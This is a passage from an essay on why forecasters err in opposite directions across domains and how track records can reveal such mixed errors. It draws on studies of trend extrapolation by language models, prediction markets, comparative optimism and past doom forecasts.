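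| Week 10 | Halved | 75 | 1,000 | About 13 times too low |

The forecaster used the same rule throughout, but was too optimistic before the epidemic took off, too doomy shortly before its peak, and too optimistic again as it declined. The levelling off in this example is realistic. The models in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* include people becoming more careful as deaths rise, and they produce long periods in which deaths hardly change, even though most people could still catch the disease.

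The direction of the error also depends on whether what is growing is good or bad. A forecaster who extrapolates rising infections near a peak will be too doomy about the epidemic, but one who extrapolates rising house prices near a peak will be too optimistic about the risk of a crash. One person could easily make both errors in the same year, and their record would then resemble the one on the 40 questions.

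In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger published *Is Capability a Liability?*, a study of how about 30 language models extrapolate series like these. For each series, a model gave five figures, with a 10% chance that the outcome would be below the lowest and a 10% chance that it would be above the highest. The researchers scored the whole range, then compared each model's accuracy with its general capability. In the table, a negative correlation means that more capable models forecast worse.

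| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention brings down | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth, then a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2005, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles before the vaccine, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
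| US measles before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (could be chance) |

More capable models forecast the straight-line series better, even though it also contained a sudden drop. This suggests that a broken trend causes the problem only if growth accelerates first. Influenza fits this explanation, because forecasts of even its most explosive historical outbreaks overshot much less than forecasts of the worst measles outbreaks.

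In the two sets of forecasts that Merrill and colleagues analyzed in detail, forecasts of measles and of a simulated strategy game, the error was mostly in the high figure. More capable models detected the growth more precisely and raised the high figure to match, but left the low one roughly where it was. When growth stopped, the high figure was far above the outcome.

The measles results are stronger evidence than those for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. The researchers chose those three cases knowing that the trends had broken, which guaranteed that extrapolation would look bad. For measles, they used all 1,339 seasons with adequate data, counting each state separately. Most were routine seasons in which the high figure was too high, although in severe ones it was closer to the real peak.

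Telling the models what they were forecasting helped only sometimes. Given the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, the more capable models became the more accurate ones. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

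Training a model further to act as an assistant can make the overshooting worse. Merrill and colleagues compared raw versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with versions that Meta had trained this way. On the simulated epidemics, the training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for a smaller model and 63% for a larger one.

The study tested models, and people may extrapolate differently. It gave the models only the rising part of each epidemic, so it is a much better test of overshooting near the peak than of complacency before growth begins. More capable models did better (+0.45) on yes/no questions about the simulated game, even though their long-range numerical forecasts were worse. A record of only yes/no questions could therefore completely fail to show this fault.

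Researchers could tell extrapolation from compression by showing forecasters the same epidemic cut off at different weeks. If forecasters extrapolate, their predictions would go from too low to too high as the cut-off approached the peak. If they compress, their predictions would stay close to ordinary numbers throughout, so they would be far too low when cases were about to reach 3,600 and would not predict 38,400.

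### Misjudging how people will respond

Whether a threat becomes a disaster often depends on what people do about it. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do. The examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. In each case, Schubert says, there could have been a catastrophe if people hadn't worked to prevent it.

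Schubert gives two reasons for this "sleepwalk bias." It is partly trend extrapolation, because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will stop it. People also confuse forecasts with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

A reader replied with cases in which people did sleepwalk into disaster. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. German generals did not stop Hitler from invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The *Titanic* took more than two and a half hours to sink, yet its crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before the 2008 crash, traders assumed that the authorities had already solved the problem of recessions.

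Schubert answered that a disaster caused by inaction shows the opposite bias only if somebody wrongly expected people to act. The traders are a good example because they were relying on a rescue. The *Titanic* is a weaker example unless we know what people expected of its crew. Schubert also said that the claim was about averages, so people could still sometimes sleepwalk into disaster.

After this exchange, Schubert listed conditions that make inaction more likely. A disaster may arrive too fast or be hard to see coming. Voters may have more immediate worries. The people who need to cooperate may be in conflict, or each may wait for the others to act. The problem may also be harder to solve than it looked. Schubert guessed that forecasters pay too little attention to these differences, so they sometimes expect too much action but more often expect too little.

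Assuming that people respond equally well to every crisis would produce errors in both directions, even if the forecaster's view of human nature was right on average. Suppose an epidemic and a war would each cause 100 units of damage if nobody responded, and a forecaster assumes that people will prevent half the damage from any crisis. The forecast is 50 units for each. If people actually prevent 80% of the damage from the epidemic and 20% of the damage from the war, the outcomes are 20 and 80. The forecaster is 30 units too doomy about the epidemic and 30 units too optimistic about the war because they expected the responses to vary less than they did, which is another form of compression.

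Nobody in the exchange had a representative sample of predictions, so we can't tell from these cases whether people usually expect too much action or too little. Schubert and the critic each picked memorable examples, and another reader pointed out that a proper test would need a fair selection of warnings.

The evidence from epidemics is better. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* compares models of the first wave of COVID-19, using data on deaths from 20 places in the United States. In at least 18 of them, models in which people spread the virus less as deaths rose fitted the data better than a model with a constant transmission rate. The constant-rate model underestimated how contagious the virus was but overestimated the total number of infections. This is probably because a single rate has to fit both the fast early spread and the slower spread after people become careful,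 so it is too low at first and too high later. A modeller who leaves out changes in behaviour can therefore be too optimistic about how fast an epidemic will spread at first and too doomy about how many people it will infect.

A forecast can also change how people respond to a crisis. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, simulated an epidemic in which people reduced their contacts in response to the course of the disease or to forecasts of it. The peak was lower when people responded faster. A forecast that leads people to act quickly can therefore look like a false alarm, because their response lowered the peak.

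Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and that chance falls by one percentage point for every two percentage points in the published forecast.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of disaster | Signed error over many such cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | −45 points |
| 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | +30 points |

The forecaster who publishes 60% looks 30 points too doomy, although 60% was correct before anyone heard it and publishing it halved the risk. The forecaster who publishes 40% has a perfect record but leaves the public facing a 40% risk instead of 30%. A track record measures only accuracy, so here it favors the less useful forecast. The public's response to a forecast also makes its error larger. A forecast 20 points above the stable value of 40% ends up 30 points above the resulting risk, and a forecast 30 points below the stable value ends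 up 45 points too low.

The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that forecasts of these risks sometimes can't be accurate, because the risk changes whenever someone states it. A reader replied that if the risk changes smoothly with the stated number, some forecast must stay accurate after it is stated, as 40% does in the table. The reader is right, but a forecaster can find that number only by knowing how strongly people will react.

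The essay recommends giving separate forecasts for different responses, such as a 60% chance of a crisis if nobody acts and 30% if governments do. This lets a forecaster warn people without exaggerating. Some disagreements about AI risk may also arise because some people assume that companies and governments will work hard on safety and others assume that they won't.

Researchers can check whether forecasters misjudged how people would respond to a crisis by putting the actual response into the original projection, much as Hausfather and colleagues did with greenhouse gas levels in old climate projections. Sealed forecasts would isolate the effect of publication, because nobody can act on a forecast they haven't read. If sealed forecasts of preventable disasters were also too doomy, the forecasters underestimated what people would do without the warning. Neither misjudged responses nor publication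 should affect the accuracy of forecasts of how often large earthquakes happen, since nobody can prevent them.

### Comparing oneself with everyone else

Psychologists have also found mixed errors in how people compare their own future with other people's. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, asked 50 students whether they were more or less likely than the average person in their course to experience 28 events. Some events were common, such as owning a car or having their heart broken, and others were rare, such as owning an aeroplane or having a heart attack before the age of 40. The table shows the average answers on a scale from −3 (much less likely to happen to me) to +3 (much more likely).

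| | Common events | Rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Good events | +0.84 (too optimistic) | −0.91 (too doomy) |
| Bad events | +0.26 (too doomy) | −1.21 (too optimistic) |

Students thought common events, good or bad, were more likely to happen to them than to others, and rare events less likely. Kruger and Burrus attribute this to people thinking about their own chances and forgetting that everyone else's are similar. A student who reasons "I probably won't have a heart attack before 40" concludes that they are safer than average, even though the average student probably won't have one either.

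Chambers, Windschitl and Suls (2003), in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism*, made the same events rarer or more common by changing the period in the question. Students compared their chances with other people's for events such as buying their dream home within 6 years or within 32. On a scale from −4 to +4, the average answer was −0.64 for short periods and +0.66 for long ones. In another study, 63 students rated 64 events and were too optimistic about 18, too doomy about 13 and not clearly biased about the other 33. Nearly all the biased answers fitted the pattern of rare and common events.

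Harris and colleagues object that people with no bias at all could produce much of this pattern. They imagine a population in which 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future. The 6% correctly answer +3, because they are at much greater risk than average. The other 94% answer −1, because they are somewhat safer than average. The group's average is then

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

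Everyone has told the truth, but their answers look optimistic because the scale doesn't go high enough for the few people who will get cancer to balance the many who won't. Small samples make the problem worse because they are more likely to include too few people who will get cancer than too many. Harris and colleagues designed five studies to deal with such problems and found no evidence of optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones, which is an error towards doom.

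The objection probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Most people can be safer than the average person but not safer than the person in the exact middle of the group, so Kruger and Burrus ran a second study in which students compared themselves with that middle person, and the pattern remained. Chambers and colleagues found that the effect of the time period was only about half as large when students compared the average student with themselves instead of the other way round. If the limited scale were the only cause, the effect should be equally large in both directions, so the wording seems to change how people think about the question.

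In these studies, students judged their personal risks compared with other students', which doesn't show how anyone forecasts a pandemic or a war. The bias towards doom also depends on how the question is asked. When Kruger and Burrus asked students to estimate their own chance and the other person's separately, the students were slightly optimistic even about common bad events. Forecasters in tournaments estimate the probability of an event without comparing themselves to an average person, so this mechanism probably explains little of their mixed errors. It could matter more when people judge whether their own country is safer than others.

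For rare bad events, self-centred comparison also works in the opposite direction to compression. Suppose 6% of people will get a disease, and someone at average risk puts their own chance at 8% and the average person's at 12%. Both estimates are too doomy, as compression would make them, but the person still believes they are safer than average. Researchers have to ask for both numbers, because the comparison alone would make this person look like an optimist.

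### When one mistake brings more blame

Forecasters may also publish a number that differs from the one they believe. Suppose a health official gets nine times as much blame per death for forecasting too few as for forecasting too many. The official minimizes expected blame by publishing a figure with a 90% chance of being high enough. If they think the toll is equally likely to be above or below 3,000, but see a 10% chance of more than 10,000 deaths, that figure is 10,000.

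Finance can reverse the incentives, because a regulator who warns about a bank might start a run on it. If false alarms bring nine times as much blame as missed crises, the same reasoning favours a figure with only a 10% chance of being high enough. Someone who moved between the two fields could issue forecasts that were too doomy about epidemics and too optimistic about banks without changing any private belief. Experts who defend a false alarm as "the right mistake" are openly treating one kind of error as worse than the other.

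People may not shift their numbers as far as this calculation suggests. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, people adjusted their estimates when the penalties for overestimating and underestimating differed, but by less than they should have, given how little they knew. Someone who is too sure of an estimate sees little need for a margin of safety. The experiment dealt with penalties in general, and public blame may have a stronger effect.

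Comparing an official's published forecast with a confidential one, made at the same time and scored only for accuracy, would show how much of the error comes from fear of blame. If the official privately expects 3,000 deaths but publishes 10,000, the difference is deliberate, and forecasting training would not remove it.

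## How can mixed errors be detected in a track record?

To find mixed errors in a track record, a researcher has to collect every forecast the person made, and choose the domains and define the bad outcomes before looking at the results. The researcher then calculates the signed error in each domain and tests whether the domains differ by more than chance would explain, because without this test almost everybody will seem to have mixed errors. The last step is to shrink the estimates to allow for luck.

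An unbiased forecaster scored in six domains will usually show errors in both directions by luck alone. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance that all six signs match is 2 in 64, so the errors will be mixed about 97% of the time. A forecaster who leans doomy enough to have an 80% chance of a positive error in each domain would still show at least one negative error 74% of the time.

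### Collecting every forecast

People mostly remember a profession's failures, which can make well-calibrated forecasts seem to have mixed errors. Suppose epidemiologists and economists each give 20 possible crises in their field a 20% chance, and 4 happen in each field. Both groups are perfectly calibrated. But if the public remembers only the 16 epidemics that didn't happen and the 4 financial crashes that did, the remembered forecasts are 20 points too high for epidemics and 80 points too low for crashes.

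A famous success is also weak evidence of good judgement. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will occasionally be right when everyone else is wrong. Sung Won Sohn, an economist in the newspaper's survey, was one of the few to predict a burst of high inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters, according to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

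Judging forecasters only after disasters causes a similar problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part of each outcome, while an "extremist" knew the same part but always added 2.5 to the forecast. The table shows each forecaster's average error, ignoring sign.

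| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist was about four times worse overall but better on the extreme cases, the ones journalists and inquiries examine. That scrutiny can have serious consequences for forecasters. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

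Researchers can avoid the dilemma by grouping forecasts by the predicted value rather than the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. A good forecast for a slow-selling item might be two a day, which is too high on any day when nobody buys one. Because sales can't be negative, an evaluator who looks only at items with no sales will find overestimates and no underestimates, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A fair test is to average the sales of all the items with a forecast of two and compare that average with two.

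Grouping forecasts by domain is also fair, provided that a question's domain doesn't depend on its outcome. "Outbreaks reported to the health ministry" is a suitable domain because it includes outbreaks that faded away. "Pandemics" would leave those out if an outbreak counted as one only after it had spread around the world. People went back to check the well-known forecasts of Ebola, COVID-19 and the 2021 inflation because of how those events turned out, so those forecasts are a poor sample too.

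### Waiting for the deadline

Researchers should also leave out questions whose deadlines haven't passed, even if the answers are already known. Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. If it happens, the question resolves early, but if it doesn't, the question stays open until the deadline. A record scored before the deadline therefore includes too many questions where the event happened.

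Metaculus illustrates how early resolutions can distort a track record with 100 questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving yes at some point in ten years. After one year, about two have resolved, both yes. On those two, a perfect forecaster who said 20% has a Brier score of 0.64, while someone who said 50% has a better score of 0.25. Over the full ten years, the perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.16 and the other's is still 0.25. If the events are crises, the perfect forecaster looks 80 percentage points too optimistic after the first year.

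Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found the same distortion in real data. Of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 (1.7%) had deadlines after the date of the analysis, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including these questions raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

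The bias can be much larger in a single domain. If 20 of 100 completed questions on wars resolved yes, adding 5 that resolved yes early would raise the share from 20% to 24%. The share would hardly change in a domain with quarterly questions, such as inflation. The direction of the bias also depends on whether the event is good or bad. Wars that start early make a forecaster look too optimistic, while vaccines approved early make the same person look too doomy, because the bad outcome is that no vaccine arrives. Someone with perfectly calibrated long-range forecasts of both could therefore appear to have mixed errors.

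Lehmann's remedy is to score only questions whose deadlines have passed, which can mean a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that gave the area near Ridgecrest less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. Earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck there in 2019, but researchers can't properly score the full set of forecasts until 2038. If the agency had given a separate probability for each year, researchers could already score the years that have passed.

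### Fixing the rules in advance

Metaculus recommends committing to the whole method of analysis before collecting any data. A plan for detecting mixed errors should define the domains and the bad outcomes. It should also state which forecast counts if a person revised it several times, how to classify a question such as "Will a pandemic cause a recession?", and which statistical test to use.

Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Metaculus points out that if 100 fair coins are tossed five times each, about three will land heads every time. If a researcher tests all 15 pairs of six domains at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference for an unbiased forecaster is more than a third.

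### Testing whether the domains differ

In the 40-question record, the forecaster gave every crisis a 20% chance. Of the 20 epidemics, 1 happened, and of the 20 financial crises, 7 did. If the true chance was always 20%, one epidemic or none would happen 7% of the time, and seven or more financial crises would happen 9% of the time. Neither result by itself meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, even before allowing for an error in the other direction.

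The contrast between the domains is less likely to be luck. If the 8 events were spread at random among the 40 questions, at most one or at least seven would fall on the epidemic questions 4.4% of the time, which is the p-value from Fisher's exact test. The test works here because every forecast was 20%, so a difference in outcomes is also a difference in signed error. When forecasts vary, a researcher can simulate the outcomes thousands of times from the stated probabilities and count how often the domains differ by at least as much as they did. Here that happens about 3% of the time.

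Comparing the domains directly also prevents the common mistake of assuming that they differ because one has a significant error and the other doesn't. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, describe an imaginary drug trial in which the drug significantly reduces deaths among patients over 50 but not among younger ones. The estimated benefit is almost identical, with the risk of death 27% lower in the older group and 29% lower in the younger. The younger group's result isn't significant because that group is smaller, and a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.89. Similarly, a forecaster with a significant error on 200 epidemic questions and a non-significant one on 20 financial questions may be equally doomy about both.

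With more than two domains, one overall test can replace the many pairs. Godolphin and colleagues use Cochran's Q, which squares each group's distance from the average, divides it by the variance that chance would produce, and adds up the results. Suppose the forecaster had answered 20 questions in each of six domains, always saying 20%, with these results:

| Domain | Came true | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
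| Epidemics | 1 of 20 | +15 points |
| Wars | 3 of 20 | +5 points |
| Earthquakes | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Famines | 5 of 20 | −5 points |
| Finance | 7 of 20 | −15 points |

Q is 6.25, with a p-value of about 0.28, so an unbiased forecaster would often produce a table like this. The unchanged epidemic and finance rows gave a p-value of 0.044 when they were the only two domains, but they are unremarkable as the two extremes of six. If a researcher chose those two after seeing all six and reported only them, the significant result would be a product of the selection.

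A significant difference doesn't prove that the errors have opposite signs, because the forecaster could be too doomy about epidemics and calibrated on finance. Medical statisticians call it a "qualitative interaction" when one treatment is better for some patients and worse for others. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* describes a test for this by Gail and Simon, which compares the hypothesis that the effect has the same direction in women and men with the hypothesis that the directions are opposite.

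With two domains, a test for errors in opposite directions needs good evidence of the direction in each, so its p-value is that of the domain with weaker evidence. In the 40-question record, that domain is finance, with a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence that the errors point in opposite directions is therefore slightly weaker than the evidence that the forecaster treats the domains differently. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* notes that the standard tests for opposite directions are not very powerful, so they will often miss real mixed errors. Godolphin and colleagues say that researchers sometimes relax the significance threshold for subgroup differences from 5% to 10% because of low power, but should agree on this in advance.

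### How many questions it takes

Most track records are too short to reveal even a large bias. The table shows roughly how many independent questions a researcher needs for an 80% chance of getting a significant result at the 5% level, if the forecaster always says 20%.

| What the researcher wants to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points too doomy in one domain (10% happen) | 107 |
| 10 points too optimistic in one domain (30% happen) | 137 |
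| One domain 10 points too doomy, another 10 points too optimistic | 62 in each |
| One domain calibrated, another 10 points too optimistic | 293 in each |

Opposite errors are easier to detect than errors that differ only in degree because the gap between the domains is twice as large. With only 20 questions, a researcher would detect a 10-point bias in a single domain about 11% or 12% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament, covering at least five subjects, an average of fewer than eight each.

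Drawing a full calibration curve takes still more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases in which the event happened and 200 in which it didn't. If a fifth of the forecast crises happen, reaching that minimum takes 1,000 questions.

Rare disasters are the hardest to study. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 30 disasters, another gives 8%, and none happens. If the first is right, the chance of no disasters was 74%, and if the second is right, it was 8%, so neither forecast fails a test at the 5% level. The record still favors the first forecaster, because it is nine times as likely under the 1% forecasts. A listener who had thought the two equally credible should now be 90% sure of the first. But a listener with good independent reasons to believe the 8% figure could reasonably keep believing it.

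Doctors have the same difficulty when a drug trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients has the side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. For 30 questions with no events, the rule gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 such questions.

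Researchers can avoid waiting for real outcomes by asking about simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran computer games partway, gave 24 language models a written report on the state of each game, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each game 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. They used the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability, so they could measure errors even on very rare events.

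All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events. In a city-building game, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In a strategy game, every model also overestimated rare events but underestimated events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. In the city-building game, some models overestimated events in that range and others underestimated them.

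These opposite errors are not clear evidence of compression, because Lee and colleagues sorted the questions by true probability, and random mistakes alone then push forecasts of rare events upwards. The errors also depended on how high or low a model's forecasts were in general. In the strategy game, the models that gave the lowest forecasts for rare events also tended to give the lowest for mid-range ones (correlation 0.94), which improved their accuracy on rare events but reduced it on mid-range ones.

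### Twenty questions about one epidemic

The sample sizes above are correct only if the questions are independent, but questions about the same crisis usually aren't. In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox by the end of the year. The answers all depended partly on how widely the virus spread, so a forecaster who overestimated its spread could be wrong 15 times because of one mistake.

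Metaculus suggests giving related questions less weight. Each question in a group of *N* gets a weight of log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1), so three questions count as 1.5. The 15 mpox questions would each get a weight of 0.25 and together count as 3.75. Metaculus acknowledges that the right weight is partly a matter of judgement. In a tournament for forecasting bots, weighting moved one bot from 13th place to 6th and another from 18th to 36th, even though the second had answered more than 100 questions.

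If researchers can estimate how strongly the outcomes correlate, they can use a standard formula instead:

equivalent independent questions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair provide about as much information as three independent ones. If all 20 epidemic questions in the 40-question record were about one outbreak and were correlated this strongly, the signed error of +15 would have a standard error of about 23 points instead of 9, and would be almost no evidence of bias.

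Different crises can also share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many questions about 2025, and that COVID-19 affected almost everything. A forecaster who assumed that one candidate would win could do very well or very badly on dozens of questions because of that one guess. The paper recommends testing forecasters over several periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that the same election affects the results in only one of them.

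Researchers can't use a track record from 2020 alone to separate bias in forecasts of epidemics from bias in forecasts of recessions, because the same virus caused both that year's epidemic and its recession. They can allow for shared causes by resampling whole crises instead of single questions, which shows how much the result depends on one or two crises.

### Fitting an intercept and a slope

Once a record is long enough, a researcher can check whether mixed errors come from compression or from a lean in each domain. Logistic recalibration fits this line to the forecasts and outcomes:

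log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the forecast

The intercept *a* is the lean at a 50% forecast, and the slope *b* is above 1 for compressed forecasts and below 1 for ones that are too extreme. The 40-question record isn't enough to estimate the slope, because the forecaster always said 20% and fitting a line requires at least two different forecasts. Assuming a slope of 1, the intercept is −1.56 for epidemics and +0.77 for finance. Although both errors were 15 percentage points, the forecaster's odds were 4.75 times too high for epidemics and 2.15 times too low for finance.

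*BRcal* (2024), which describes a software package for this kind of recalibration, converts the fit into a probability that the forecaster is calibrated. Its approximation gives sensible results with as few as 30 forecasts. Applied to the 40 questions, with one lean per domain and even starting odds, it gives about a 64% chance that the forecaster was calibrated in both domains. This is higher than the p-value of 0.044 might suggest because the approximation penalises each extra number it has to fit, and the two leans don't improve the fit to the 40 outcomes enough to offset that penalty.

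The largest subject-by-subject application of the method is to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. The table shows some of the Kalshi results. Its last column gives estimates that don't assume a straight line.

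| Domain | Slope in the last hour | Slope 2 to 7 days ahead | Slope over a month ahead | Share that happened when the price was 75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 89% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 78% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 77% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every point before the event, and Le found the same on Polymarket. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, perhaps because traders overreacted to the latest weather forecasts, but too close to 50% before then.

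Slopes can produce mixed errors even when the market has no lean in either domain. At a slope of 1.83, a political event priced at 10 cents has about a 2% chance of happening. At a slope of 0.69, a weather event at the same price has about an 18% chance. If both events are bad, the market is too doomy about politics and too optimistic about the weather. Correcting those prices requires the slope, because adding or subtracting a constant would make the prices of likely events less accurate.

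Opposite errors can cancel out within a domain as well as across domains, and Le found a case of this in politics. Between one and three hours before the result, the slope for politics as a whole was 0.93, which looks close to perfect. But contracts on the Electoral College had a slope of 1.81, and those on the Trump administration, which made up 63% of the trades, had a slope of 1.08. A small group of contracts on the Biden administration had a slope of −0.14, meaning that higher prices went with slightly lower chances, probably because hardly anyone was still trading them.

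This study is weaker evidence about mixed errors than its size suggests. It measures markets rather than individual forecasters, and the traders who set political prices may never have traded on the weather. Le focuses on the slope, which doesn't show whether prices were too pessimistic or too optimistic. The intercepts average −0.15 for weather and almost exactly zero for politics, but they show whether "yes" happened more or less often than the price implied, and "yes" is often not the bad outcome. Le also left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the results don't cover the rarest events.

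The 353 million trades contain much less information than their number suggests, because thousands of trades can depend on one election. When Le grouped trades by event to account for this, the standard errors were about 50 times larger than if every trade had been independent. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the data are about as informative as one independent trade for every 2,500 recorded.

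### Shrinking the errors

An unusually large signed error is usually part real and part luck, so the best estimate of the real error is smaller than the observed one. Shrinkage pulls the observed error towards an average. The share of the error to keep is

weight = *S*² / (*S*² + *L*²)

where *S* is the typical size of real errors across domains, and *L* is the typical error due to luck.

If real errors average zero across domains with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimated error on epidemics should be smaller than the observed +15 points. With 20 independent questions and a true chance of about 20%, the error due to luck has a standard deviation of 8.9 points. The observed error therefore gets a weight of 100/(100 + 80), or 0.56, which shrinks the estimate to +8.3. Its 95% range is about −5 to +21, which includes zero.

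The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how much of the same +15 points remains in other cases. The last column counts 20 questions on one outbreak as three independent ones.

| Assumed size of real errors | 20 independent questions | 100 independent questions | 20 questions on one outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | +3.6 | +9.1 | +0.7 |
| 10 points | +8.3 | +12.9 | +2.4 |
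| 20 points | +12.5 | +14.4 | +6.4 |

If other forecasters answered the same epidemic questions and were 8 points too doomy on average, it makes more sense to shrink this forecaster's error towards +8 than towards zero. With the same weight, the estimate would be +11.9.

Researchers should ideally estimate the size of real errors from many domains or forecasters. Le did this for slopes, using 216 combinations of domain, time before the result and size of trade. About half of the variation between the raw slopes was noise. Accounting for this noise reduced the difference from the average from +0.156 to +0.107 for politics and from −0.090 to −0.072 for weather. Both remained clearly different from the average.

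A researcher can't estimate the size of real errors from a record with only two domains, so they have to base it on other forecasters or guess, and a careful researcher would report the result for several values. Assuming 10 points reduces the error on finance to −8.3 and the gap between the two domains from 30 points to about 17.

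## Does a record on past crises say anything about an unprecedented catastrophe?

A track record can show that a forecaster is too sure of dramatic predictions or keeps misjudging one kind of process. It is much weaker evidence on whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster, such as human extinction, is 1% or 10%. Some writers treat failed predictions of doom as a reason to discount new ones. Others count a failed prediction only against the person who made it, and still others think that no track record can support any estimate of the probability of extinction.

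### Russell on nuclear war and Ehrlich on famine

Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, argued that people should be skeptical of fears about AI because earlier prophets of doom were wrong. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75% of animal species to disappear before 2000. The geologist Colin Campbell expected world oil production to peak around 2022 and thought the consequences might include human extinction. Campbell's forecast had not clearly failed when Bailey wrote, because people can recognise a peak only years later, but production has since set new records.

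Russell's odds amount to a 75% chance of extinction by 2000, or about 3.7% a year if the risk was constant. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% would have given humanity a 95% chance of reaching 2000, compared with Russell's 25%, so humanity's survival favours the lower estimate by 3.8 to 1. This is evidence against Russell's estimate, but a single outcome can't show how far off it was.

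Ehrlich's forecast failed more clearly. Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026) quotes a 1967 article in which he predicted famines between 1970 and 1985 that would starve hundreds of millions of people to death. His 1968 book, *The Population Bomb*, put them in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions in those years, far fewer than he predicted. According to figures in Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), even in the 1960s, which included the worst of China's Great Leap Forward famine, large famines killed 29.7 million people, less than a sixth of the deaths Ehrlich predicted.

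Population Connection, a campaign group Ehrlich helped found, replies that he meant his warnings to prevent famine, and that nobody could have foreseen how much the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution would raise yields. The forecast's failure would count for less if the book had only described what would happen without action, but it said that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The new varieties were not a complete surprise either, since an American official coined the phrase "Green Revolution" in March 1968, shortly before the book came out.

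Russell also made a serious error towards optimism. In *Which Way to Peace?* (1936) he argued for British disarmament because he believed an unarmed Britain would have little to fear from Nazi Germany. In April 1940 Germany invaded Denmark, which was neutral and barely armed, and Russell dropped his opposition to the war that year. A listener in 1963 who adjusted Russell's estimate of the chance of nuclear war to correct for his complacency in the 1930s would have raised it and made it less accurate.

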